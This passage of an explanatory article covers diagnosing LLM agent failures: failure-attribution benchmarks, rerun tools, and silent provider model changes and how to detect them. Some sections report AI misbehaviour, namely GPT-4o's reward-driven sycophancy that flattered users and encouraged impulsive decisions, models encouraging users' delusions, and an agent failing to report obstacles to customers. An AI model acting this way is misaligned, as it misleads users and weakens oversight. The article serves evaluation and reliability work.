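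Some changes are hard to separate. In Codex, for example, the default instructions change with the model. An investigator can treat the new model and its instructions as one change, or try the new model with the old instructions. The second option may introduce new failures, because the old instructions weren't designed for the new model.

Tests can also affect one another. If the refund agent issues real refunds during a test, those customers will already have their money when the next configuration is tested. An agent with memory can carry notes from one test into the next. The shop should use a test payment account and restore the same copy of its records and the agent's memory before every run. It should also alternate between configurations instead of testing one on Monday and another on Tuesday, so that a change in the provider's serving software affects both.

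The cost of a full search doubles with each added change. Ten changes have 1,024 combinations, which would cost over $700,000 to test at $700 each. To prevent this, tianpan.co recommends changing no more than two components between scheduled tests, which limits a full search to four combinations. The shop can apply this rule only to its own releases, because its provider may update the serving software in the same week and its customers may start asking for different things.

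## What a trace of the failed run can show

Testing configurations takes hundreds of new runs, but the shop already has traces of the runs that failed. It could read one, find the step where the run went wrong and work back to the change that caused it. Starting this way takes little effort, but readers often pick the wrong step, and even the right step may not show which change caused the failure.

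### Naming the step

Finding the step that made a run fail is known as failure attribution. Researchers usually define that step as the earliest decisive error in the run. An error is decisive if replacing the agent's action at that step with a correct one, and letting the agent continue from there, would make the run succeed.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Annotators judged which agent and step were responsible for each failure, and language models then tried to reach the same answers by reading the traces. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were also not accurate enough on steps to be useful.

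Two annotators can reasonably disagree about where a run went wrong. In *Who&When Pro*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) avoided this by planting the errors themselves. They replayed a successful run exactly up to some step, injected an error there and let the agent carry on. If the run then failed, they knew which step was responsible. They made 12,326 failed runs this way, using tasks from 26 existing benchmarks.

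*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested current methods on both benchmarks. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, read each trace either all at once or one step at a time. The paper's own method, also called ReCast, feeds the trace to an open model and trains a small network to rank the steps from the numbers that model computes internally.

| Method | Who&When, automatically built systems | Who&When, hand-built systems | Who&When Pro, text runs |
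|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole trace at once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

On the original benchmark, even the best of these methods picks the wrong step more often than the right one. Scores on Who&When Pro are much higher, partly because planted errors are easier to find. Every step before the planted error comes from a successful run, so the first mistake a reader notices is usually the planted one. When agents fail on their own, the trace often contains several errors. In *TRAIL*, another collection, 81.1% of the 143 traces have more than one marked error, and the average is about four per trace, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026).

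### Planted errors that give themselves away

A planted error can also look different from an ordinary step. Who&When Pro creates its errors by adding an instruction to the model's prompt at one step (Xu and Gao, 2026, *Auditing Failure Attribution*). Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scored each step by its words, without seeing the task or any other step. In the two agent systems whose traces include the agent's reasoning, the classifier found the planted error in 95% and 100% of runs.

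Finding many of these errors should require reading more than one step. In one run, the agent says a book is ready to be put away, although an earlier step shows that it never found the book. The classifier picked out the bad step without comparing it with earlier ones, so a high score on these runs doesn't show that a method compared the steps.

In one of the two systems, the planted error is even easier to find because the agent's reasoning stops after it. Choosing the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these runs, and both scored at least 99.7%, about 41 points above GPT-4.1. When they added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which weren't trained on these runs, fell by at most 9.

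Over half of the text runs in Who&When Pro come from these two systems. ReCast was trained on other runs from the same benchmark, so its 91.4% may depend heavily on such signs. Its scores on Who&When, for which it was trained on separate data, are probably a better guide to how it would do on the shop's traces.

Xu and Gao found a similar pattern in a benchmark that mixes planted and natural failures. A classifier that saw one step at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A team choosing a diagnostic tool should therefore check how well it works on natural failures.

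Some traces also lack the evidence a reader needs. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that existing benchmarks record agents' outputs but omit their inputs, which developers use when they debug. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports a gain of up to 76.5% from using full traces. In the coat case, a trace with only the model's outputs would show a refund but no reason for it. A trace with the full order record would be misleading, because the harness had cut off the purchase date before the model saw the record. The shop needs to save the exact prompt for every model call.

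### Why reading finds correlations

A transcript contains only what happened, so it can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the refund agent skipped the policy lookup in a run that ended badly. A reader will probably blame the skipped lookup, but the agent may skip it just as often in runs that end well, and it might have made the same refund after reading the policy.

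Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from a study that sorted agents' failures into 14 types. One type was failing to check the work properly, but the study reported that this was also common in successful runs. Comparing failed traces with successful ones would catch some mistaken diagnoses of this kind, but it wouldn't show whether a behaviour causes failures or just tends to occur on hard requests.

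A method can also score well without reading the trace. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) report that always naming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on several existing test sets. They therefore score a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run.

The test uses a simulated online shop where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. It covers 62 runs in which an agent failed and kept failing when restarted. A second model, the diagnoser, reads the whole run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step and carries out the new action, and the original agent then continues on its own. This happens five times.

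The researchers also repeat the agent's original action at the same step five times, as a placebo, and subtract the success rate of these reruns, because agents sometimes recover on a second try. When they repeated the original action at randomly chosen steps, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded.

Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with a gain of 32.3 points, which rose to 47.4 when it was allowed to reason for longer. With only 62 runs, none of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Current models can often find a useful place to intervene, but they miss many failures.

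Agreeing with other readers was a different skill from repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the most popular step on 87% of the failures, more often than any other model, but ranked eighth at repairs. Diagnoses also varied between attempts. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures twice, it chose the same step both times for 74% of them.

In one run, the agent paid a customer's compensation but sent an inadequate email at step 43. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email, and at least four of the five reruns then succeeded. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five reruns succeeded, compared with none under the placebo. The usual definition would favour step 34 because it came first, although changing step 43 fixed the run more reliably.

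### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay*, released in June 2026, reruns an agent from each step in turn. The tool keeps all the actions before the chosen step, makes one intervention and lets the agent continue many times. It then compares the share of bad outcomes with what happened in the original run. There are five possible interventions:

| What the tool changes | Example for the refund agent |
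|---|---|
| Nothing, but the model decides again | The agent chooses again whether a refund is due |
| The action | The agent asks for a receipt instead of paying |
| A tool's result | The policy lookup returns a different page |
| Earlier text in the prompt | The new prompt line disappears |
| The model, from this step onward | Last week's model takes over |

The first intervention, resampling, shows whether the agent could have avoided the failure by deciding differently. But when the agent decides again at step 1, it also makes all its later decisions again, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter.

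Suppose the agent wrongly decides at step 3 that a refund is due, and that it makes this mistake half the time. Twenty reruns from each step might give these results:

| Step resampled | Bad refunds in 20 reruns |
|---|---|
| 1. Looks up the order | 10 |
| 2. Looks up the policy | 9 |
| 3. Decides that a refund is due | 11 |
| 4. Calls the refund tool | 20 |
| 5. Sends the confirmation | 20 |

Resampling step 1 prevents about half of the bad refunds, but only because it gives the agent another chance at step 3. *Causal Agent Replay* accounts for this with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step at which resampling still makes a statistically detectable difference. Here that is step 3, because the agent always issues the refund once it has decided to.

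The rule picks the last chance to avoid the failure, whereas Who&When picks the first error whose correction would have prevented it, so the two can disagree even when both are applied perfectly. The rule's answer can also depend on the number of reruns. If the agent had a 5% chance of stopping itself at step 4, 20 reruns would probably be too few to detect it. 200 reruns would almost certainly be enough, and the rule would then pick step 4 instead. The shop should look at the size of the effect at each step as well as the step the rule picks.

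When two steps cause a failure only in combination, the tool can use Shapley values to divide the responsibility between them.

The evidence that the tool works comes from artificial examples with known answers. In one, the middle of three steps decided the outcome, and the tool found it. In another, two steps had to go wrong together, and the tool gave them nearly equal shares of 0.44 and 0.45. These tests show that the calculations work on simple cases, but not how well the tool would do on a 60-step run by a real agent. Its demonstrations also use simulated tools.

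### Failures with no decisive step

*Before the Fall* measures how likely an agent is to fail from each point in a run and compares that with its chance of failing at the start. If the agent was already likely to fail at the start, no later step explains much of the failure. If the risk jumps partway through, the shortest stretch of the run that produces the jump is called a minimal failing prefix.

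The researchers tried this on small open models doing office tasks, including refunds. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a minimal failing prefix, 5 were likely from the start, and 7 gave unstable results when replayed. Of 50 more failures that they created by slightly altering the agent's evidence, memory or tool inputs, only 7 had such a prefix. The models are weak and the samples small, so the proportions may not hold for current agents. Still, when a failure is likely from the first step, the shop should compare configurations instead of continuing to search the trace.

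Other methods start with a guess about what went wrong and then test it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe two, DoVer and REFLECT. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved point in the run and resumes from there. It is designed for teams of agents with a coordinator, and *CausalFlow* notes that it needs software that can save and restore points in a run. REFLECT adds a message containing the proposed repair to the recorded conversation, then reruns the agent. It also tries placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step, which helps show whether an improvement came from a correct diagnosis or just from adding a message.

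*CausalFlow* reports repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) by replacing single steps, but it executed the repaired runs only on programming tasks. On the other three benchmarks, a model predicted whether the repair would have worked. On the programming tasks, single-step repairs fixed 41.2% of failures, while asking the model to revise its whole answer fixed 80.3%. The single-step repairs made smaller edits, which is useful for diagnosis, but a team that only wants working code would do better with the full revision.

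### A standard for claims about an agent's history

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in a run should have to test the claim. The investigator should restore the agent and its surroundings to a saved point, change only the part of the history under suspicion and let the agent continue. They describe four kinds of change:

- correcting an error in the history;
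- keeping the text the same but attributing it to a different source;
- substituting neutral text of the same length;
- inserting an error, an outdated value or a summary that was not there before.

Changing the apparent source of a false statement can greatly affect whether a model corrects it. In one cited experiment, researchers took false statements from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The model then openly corrected them 23 to 93 percentage points more often. If the refund agent repeats its own mistake about a deadline, the shop could present the same claim as coming from a customer and see whether the agent questions it.

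Editing the conversation history doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has paid a wrong refund and the investigator deletes the payment from the history, the money is still gone, and the agent continues from a history that doesn't match the shop's records. To measure the full effect of the payment, the investigator has to return to a point before it or correct both the history and the records.

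The standard also requires the investigator to measure how closely restored runs match the original, because a run restored from an identical snapshot can continue differently from the live run. For a claim about failure rates, restored and live runs must fail equally often, within a margin set in advance.

They found no such measurement reported for any of the rerun methods they reviewed, including *Causal Agent Replay*, DoVer and REFLECT. They also had language models classify 41 papers on agent failures in two separate passes. One pass found only one paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent, and the other found three. Canale and Soulis come closer to the standard. Their software repeats every action before the chosen step and checks that every result matches the original exactly, which is possible because their simulated shop has no randomness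 of its own.

The most obvious objection is cost. The failed runs that Canale and Soulis collected averaged 66 steps, so resampling each step 20 times would take 1,320 partial reruns. If a full run costs $5 and the average rerun covers half of it, diagnosing one failure would cost about $3,300. Proving that restored runs behave normally costs more. With failure rates around 50%, the shop would need about 540 restored runs and as many normal ones to show that the two rates differ by less than 10 points.

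Reruns also need a test payment account, because an agent that reaches the refund tool 20 times may issue 20 refunds. With a hosted model, customers usually can't repeat a run exactly, and they can't rerun a model the provider has retired.

The objections are good reasons not to demand a full set of reruns for every complaint. The shop can have a model read the trace and suggest one or two steps to test, then rerun only from those, with a placebo for comparison. Testing two steps takes about 80 partial reruns instead of 1,320. Until it has done these reruns, the shop should treat the model's diagnosis as a guess.

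### From the step to the change

Suppose the shop's website still has an old policy page that gives customers 60 days to return an item, although the limit is now 30. The agent looks up the page, reads it correctly and refunds a purchase made 45 days ago. The refund call follows correctly from the page, as does every other decision in the run, but someone reading the trace would probably name that call as the bad step.

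Resampling would find nothing here, because the agent would make the same refund every time. Replacing the result of the policy lookup with the current page would prevent the refund. That would show that the document is the problem, but not how it became wrong. Perhaps somebody restored an old copy last week, or nobody updated the page when the limit changed. The shop would have to check the page's edit history to find out.

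The shop can test changes more directly with the interventions in *Causal Agent Replay* if it uses its old versions as the replacements. In the earlier example, the new model misreads the refund tool's new format and pays again. The shop could return to the point where the tool reported the first refund and try three continuations: one with nothing changed, one with the old format and one with the old model. If the second payment happens only when nothing is changed, either reversion would have prevented it.

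With 20 reruns of each, this takes 60 partial runs, while testing all eight combinations takes 1,120 full runs. But the smaller test explains only one failure and can't show how much of the 12-point rise has the same cause. It would also miss any effect the new model had earlier in the run.

In *DAAF* (September 2026), Yuan, Liu and colleagues try to predict which part of an agent to replace, without any reruns at the time of diagnosis. They use a simulated telephone company's support agent. They prepared one replacement in advance for each of five parts: two pieces of the prompt, the company's policy, a support procedure and a setting that lets the agent call several tools at once.

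To train the system, the researchers added the replacements one at a time in random orders and ran the agent after each one, for a total of 5,280 runs on 220 tasks. A small network learned to predict how much each replacement would help from the customer's request, the trace and the text of the old and new versions. A separate detector looks for signs of failure, such as tool errors and user complaints. For a new run, the system recommends no change, recommends one replacement or leaves the case unresolved.

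The researchers tested it on 114 new tasks, of which the original agent had failed 83:

| Method | Chose a part whose replacement helps | Failures repaired | Successful tasks broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with no change | – | 12.05% | – |
| Language model reads the trace and chooses | 40.96% | 35.74% | 19.35% |
| DAAF | 80.72% | 62.65% | 3.23% |

Many failures had more than one acceptable repair, so a random choice among the five would have been right 37.35% of the time. The language model that read the trace therefore did little better than chance at choosing what to replace.

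DAAF's own score is harder to interpret because one replacement changed the outcome far more often than the rest. In the training runs, replacing only the support procedure changed the outcome 52.2% of the time, while each of the other four replacements did so about 1% of the time. A rule that always replaced the support procedure might do nearly as well as DAAF, but the study doesn't compare the two. Without training on the replacements' effects, the system repaired only 4.42% of failures. That shows the training mattered, but the system may have learned mainly to choose the support procedure.

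Yuan and colleagues also found that combined replacements changed the outcome 31.02% of the time, compared with 11.36% for single replacements. This fits the earlier warning about testing changes one at a time. But some of the increase may be due to chance. The original agent's results hardly varied in training, whereas an agent that succeeds about half the time will often give a different result when rerun, regardless of any replacement.

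The study also doesn't test whether DAAF can find a harmful change, because no change had made this agent worse. The replacements were attempted improvements, such as a step-by-step workflow in place of a support manual. After DAAF's repair, a second replacement, a more detailed prompt instruction, raised the share of repaired failures to 81.53%, but a better instruction can fix failures that the old one did not cause.

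The shop could adapt the method by using last week's versions as the replacements. The system would then predict which old version was most likely to help with a given request. But at $5 a run, training on 5,280 runs would cost $26,400, nearly five times as much as testing all eight combinations of the shop's three changes. The shop would probably also have to repeat much of the training after its next few releases, since the effect of a replacement depends on the rest of the agent.

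## When the model or its serving system changed

The refund shop knows that it moved to a new model, because it made the change itself. Its provider can also change the system behind the shop's requests, sometimes without announcing it. Three different events can raise the failure rate in the same way:

| Event | Example | What a customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The customer moves to a new named version | The refund shop's switch of model | Go back while the provider still runs the old version |
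| The provider puts new weights behind the same name | OpenAI's GPT-4o update in April 2025 | Use a fixed version, if there is one |
| The provider runs the same weights differently | Anthropic's serving faults in August and September 2025 | Report the problem, or rent the model through another cloud service |

When a customer uses an alias for a model, the provider can change the weights without changing the name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's alias "gpt-5-chat-latest" twice in 2025, two months apart. Another model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and graders noted how often the answers challenged or encouraged those ideas. The balance between helpful and harmful behaviour reversed between the two tests.

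The same researchers found large differences between the ChatGPT website and the programming interface (API). GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, even though they used the alias OpenAI offers for testing the website's model. Complaints about ChatGPT are therefore weak evidence that the model a shop uses through the API has changed.

### What a pinned version guarantees

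A pinned version is the kind of fixed model name described earlier. It rules out new weights, but the serving software can still change.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, measured how often the serving system behind a model name varies. OpenAI's older API returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent one prompt 11,600 times to each of six model names, with the same settings and account. Every name returned at least 37 different fingerprints. The pinned August 2024 version of GPT-4o returned 129, and the most common one came with only 10.2% of its answers.

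Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a test result is useful later only if people can tell which system was tested. They call a claim "bound" if the name in it still leads to the tested configuration, and "unbound" if it doesn't. Routine maintenance alone can make a claim unbound. By this standard, the shop's 8% failure rate is unbound because it describes last week's system, which can't be recovered from the model's name alone.

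But the fingerprints don't show that the model behaved differently, because two servers could have different fingerprints and still produce the same answers equally often. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and it has marked the feature as deprecated. Ristea and Mavroudis themselves define an unstable name as one that leads to "materially different" configurations.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

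On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing the model's name. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this tendency to please sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with a set of reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. Its engineers usually test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one update. This update included changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself.

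One new reward signal came from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The combined model did well in offline tests before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing them with the rest, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have backed them up. It relied on the positive test results and released the update. The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI's A/B tests partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the training had just begun to reward.

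By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm even though the prompt had not caused the problem. On Monday it began rolling back to the earlier model version, which took about 24 hours.

There is strong evidence that the update as a whole caused the problem, but the rollback couldn't show which part was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". To separate the effects of the changes, it would have had to train versions of the model with some of them left out. This is the factorial design the refund shop used, except that each combination needs its own training run. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any such experiment.

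OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

OpenAI could undo its mistake by restoring one earlier model. In August and September 2025 Anthropic had three separate faults in its serving systems, and they overlapped:

| Fault | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own service |
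|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Servers produced corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug affected the choice of tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to 4 September |
| | Opus 3 | Until 12 September |

The routing fault at first sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a much longer context window, according to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there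 again. Among requests to the same model through Amazon's Bedrock service, the share affected peaked at 0.18%.

A configuration mistake on some servers caused the corrupted output. Those servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an answer in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault was in a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a chip. Before the serving software picks a token, it finds the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. The compiler bug sometimes made this method return the wrong candidates, but only with certain batch sizes and model settings. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

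A workaround from the previous December had been hiding the compiler bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same thing happened in the earlier example, where someone deleted a prompt line that had been catching the refund tool's mistakes. A search of August's changes would lead to the workaround's removal, but the bug was older. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

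The faults caused different symptoms on different hardware at different rates, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows how the explanation developed. On 9 September it listed two resolved faults, while engineers were still watching for problems with Opus 4.1. On 12 September Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault. Anthropic published a postmortem describing all three faults on 17 September and marked the incident as resolved in the log. The log covered Anthropic's own services. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* reports that the routing repair on Bedrock was finished on 18 September.

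Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Another reason was that privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so they often couldn't see the failures they needed to reproduce, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* (Willison, 2025).

A small share of misrouted requests is also hard to detect statistically. Suppose 0.8% of the refund agent's runs go to the wrong servers and half of those fail. The overall failure rate then rises from 8% to about 8.3%, and the shop would need about 114,000 runs per configuration to detect the increase. If 16% of runs go to the wrong servers, the rate rises to 14.7% and about 380 runs per configuration are enough, but customers would probably have complained by then.

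Complaints about Claude Code increased again in 2026, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to changes in its products and found that the API was unaffected.

### Detecting a change from outside

A customer can't inspect the provider's servers, but can check whether the answers have changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two samples of answers to the same prompts. One sample comes from a reference, such as an open model's published weights or the same service a month ago. The other comes from the service under test. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character, and the test computes

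distance = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

If two answers from the same sample match at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different samples match at only 9, the distance between the samples is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy. It should be close to zero if the model has not changed. To find out how large a distance chance could produce, the customer pools all the answers, splits them at random many times and recomputes the distance for each split.

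Gao and colleagues tried the test on open models they had altered in known ways. Some versions stored the weights less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run, and others added a hidden watermark to the text. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% at a 5% false alarm rate. Its detection rate was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

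In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider), all running Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on "shadow APIs", which unofficially resell access to well-known models. At one reseller, both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from the official versions. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

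Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheaper method for services that reveal how probable each token was. The customer sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return, along with the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. After many repetitions, the customer averages each token's log probability and computes

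S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

A token whose probability falls from 50% to 45% contributes about 0.11 to this average. The rounding effects described earlier make the values vary a little even when the model is unchanged, so the method uses the same kind of random splits to judge whether S is too large to be due to chance.

They monitored 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. Almost all affected open models. They asked four providers about some of the changes. Two did not reply, and two said they could not share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. None of the 37 was at OpenAI. They detected no change in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, which returned 129 fingerprints in the later study. The two studies covered different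 months, but this suggests that many of the changes in fingerprint made little difference to the model's output.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the model's output text. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log probabilities. The test uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, the model's answer keeps switching between the two tokens, and a tiny change in the weights can break the tie.

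To find these prompts, the customer sends many short random ones three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The customer records 50 answers to each of five of these prompts. To check the model later, the customer collects only three answers to each prompt and measures how far the proportion of each answer has moved from the recorded one. If both tokens are equally likely for every prompt, an unchanged model would give three identical answers to each of the five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks, while a model that had come to always choose the same token for each prompt would do so in every check.

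The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a larger one.

The table compares the three methods on small, deliberate changes to open models. The score is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

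| Method | What the customer needs | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | Text at temperature 0 | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The comparison is approximate because the score for tied prompts comes from a different set of models. The researchers who designed the benchmark also invented the two cheaper methods.

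A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise well-known test prompts and treat them specially. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts private and changing them over time. They also describe a stronger safeguard, in which the provider runs the model on secure hardware that signs each answer with proof of the exact weights and settings. Customers can't set this up without the provider's help, and it would be expensive at scale.

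### When a detected change does no harm

These tests can show that a model's output changed, but not that the agent got worse. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between pairs of endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their scores differed on a set of programming problems. In one of the changes that log probability tracking found, the text of the tokens changed but the probabilities didn't, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it converts tokens to text.

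The more sensitive a test is, the more harmless changes it will find, so an alarm is a reason for the shop to rerun its refund tests. If the failure rate has risen since the alarm, the provider's change may be the cause, but the shop usually can't restore the old serving system to check. It may be able to run the same agent on the same model through another cloud service. If the failure rate rises on only one service, the cause is probably something that differs between them. This comparison could have been very informative during the worst hours of Anthropic's routing fault, because Bedrock customers were hardly affected.

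A sensitive test can also miss a harmful change. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, a check of 15 short answers would have only an 11% chance of including an affected one, and one odd answer would hardly change the result. A test that checks only the first token could miss a change that makes long answers end too soon.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a report of "no change" should state how large a change the test could have missed. If the shop's agent fails on 8% of 140 runs before an alarm and 8% of 140 runs after it, the true rate could still have risen by about six percentage points. Kaplan also recommends comparing two samples from the same model to see how much they differ when nothing has changed.

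Test settings can also affect whether a change in the model is visible. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning turned off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. An operator who turns off reasoning to save money could therefore expose a change made to the model months earlier and blame the resulting failure entirely on the new setting.

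### The 2023 dispute about ChatGPT

An early argument about ChatGPT was about whether the model had become worse or had only changed. In July 2023, Fortune reported in a headline that ChatGPT had gone from answering a simple maths problem correctly 98% of the time to just 2% (Confino, 2023). The figures came from the first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One task was to say whether a number was prime.

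Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the March version scored very high and the June version very low. They distinguished a model's capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does with a particular prompt. They argued that the study showed a change in behaviour but no loss of capability.

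Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. Its accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, so the choice of numbers did not explain the whole decline. The prompt asked the model to reason step by step. The March version did so, writing 638 characters on average, but the June version had mostly stopped following the instruction and wrote about four. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. A different prompt might have got the June version to reason step by step again.

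The programming results show why both sides were partly right. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the text invalid as a program. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed. GPT-4 had become better at writing programs, but software that ran its output directly would have broken.

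An agent's harness can also make a model's improvement look larger than it is. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia. It scored 1.2% with the March version of GPT-4 and 37.8% with a later version. The March version had often ignored the format that the harness required, and in one example it found the right answer but the harness returned an error. A change in behaviour can matter as much to an agent's operator as a loss of capability, but it may be much easier to repair, because the operator can change a prompt or the code that reads the output and keep the new model.

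### Moving to a new version

Similar problems appear when a customer chooses to upgrade. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) tested seven Claude models on 25 programming prompts. Code for logins and databases was mostly stable across versions, but structured output, which other programs have to read, changed more. Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra fields, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python, and some models added explanations when the prompt asked only for code. Any of these differences could break a harness, even if the new model were better overall.

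In this small test, the researchers ran each prompt only three to five times, by hand, through Claude's website, which doesn't let users fix the exact version or settings. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they suggest that Anthropic had silently changed its systems. Ordinary variation between runs could explain the result equally well. They also cite the fall from 52% to 10% in the share of GPT-4's code that worked as a change without a new version, but Chen and colleagues, who measured the fall, compared two dated versions.

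Their advice is still sensible. They recommend writing down what the application needs, testing each important kind of task separately and blocking an upgrade if any of them falls below its threshold. But there must be enough runs to test the threshold. One of their examples requires more than 95% of programs to pass. Even if every run succeeds, it takes 59 runs to show with 95% confidence that the true pass rate is above 95%. Five runs would show only that it is above about 55%.

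A new model can also be better in most ways but worse in one that a test of final results doesn't measure. Suppose the shop's new model makes fewer mistakes with refunds but is less likely to mention problems that blocked its work. If the refund agent can't reach the identity check, it might correctly withhold a refund without telling the customer why. The shop's test would pass that run if it checked only whether money had moved.

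Before upgrading, the shop should make some of its tools fail on purpose and check what the agent tells the customer. If the agent doesn't mention the failure when it runs on the new model, the shop can test the old and new models with and without an added instruction to report obstacles. Comparing the four combinations would show whether the instruction fixes this omission and whether it has side effects.

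## When the prompt or the surrounding software changed

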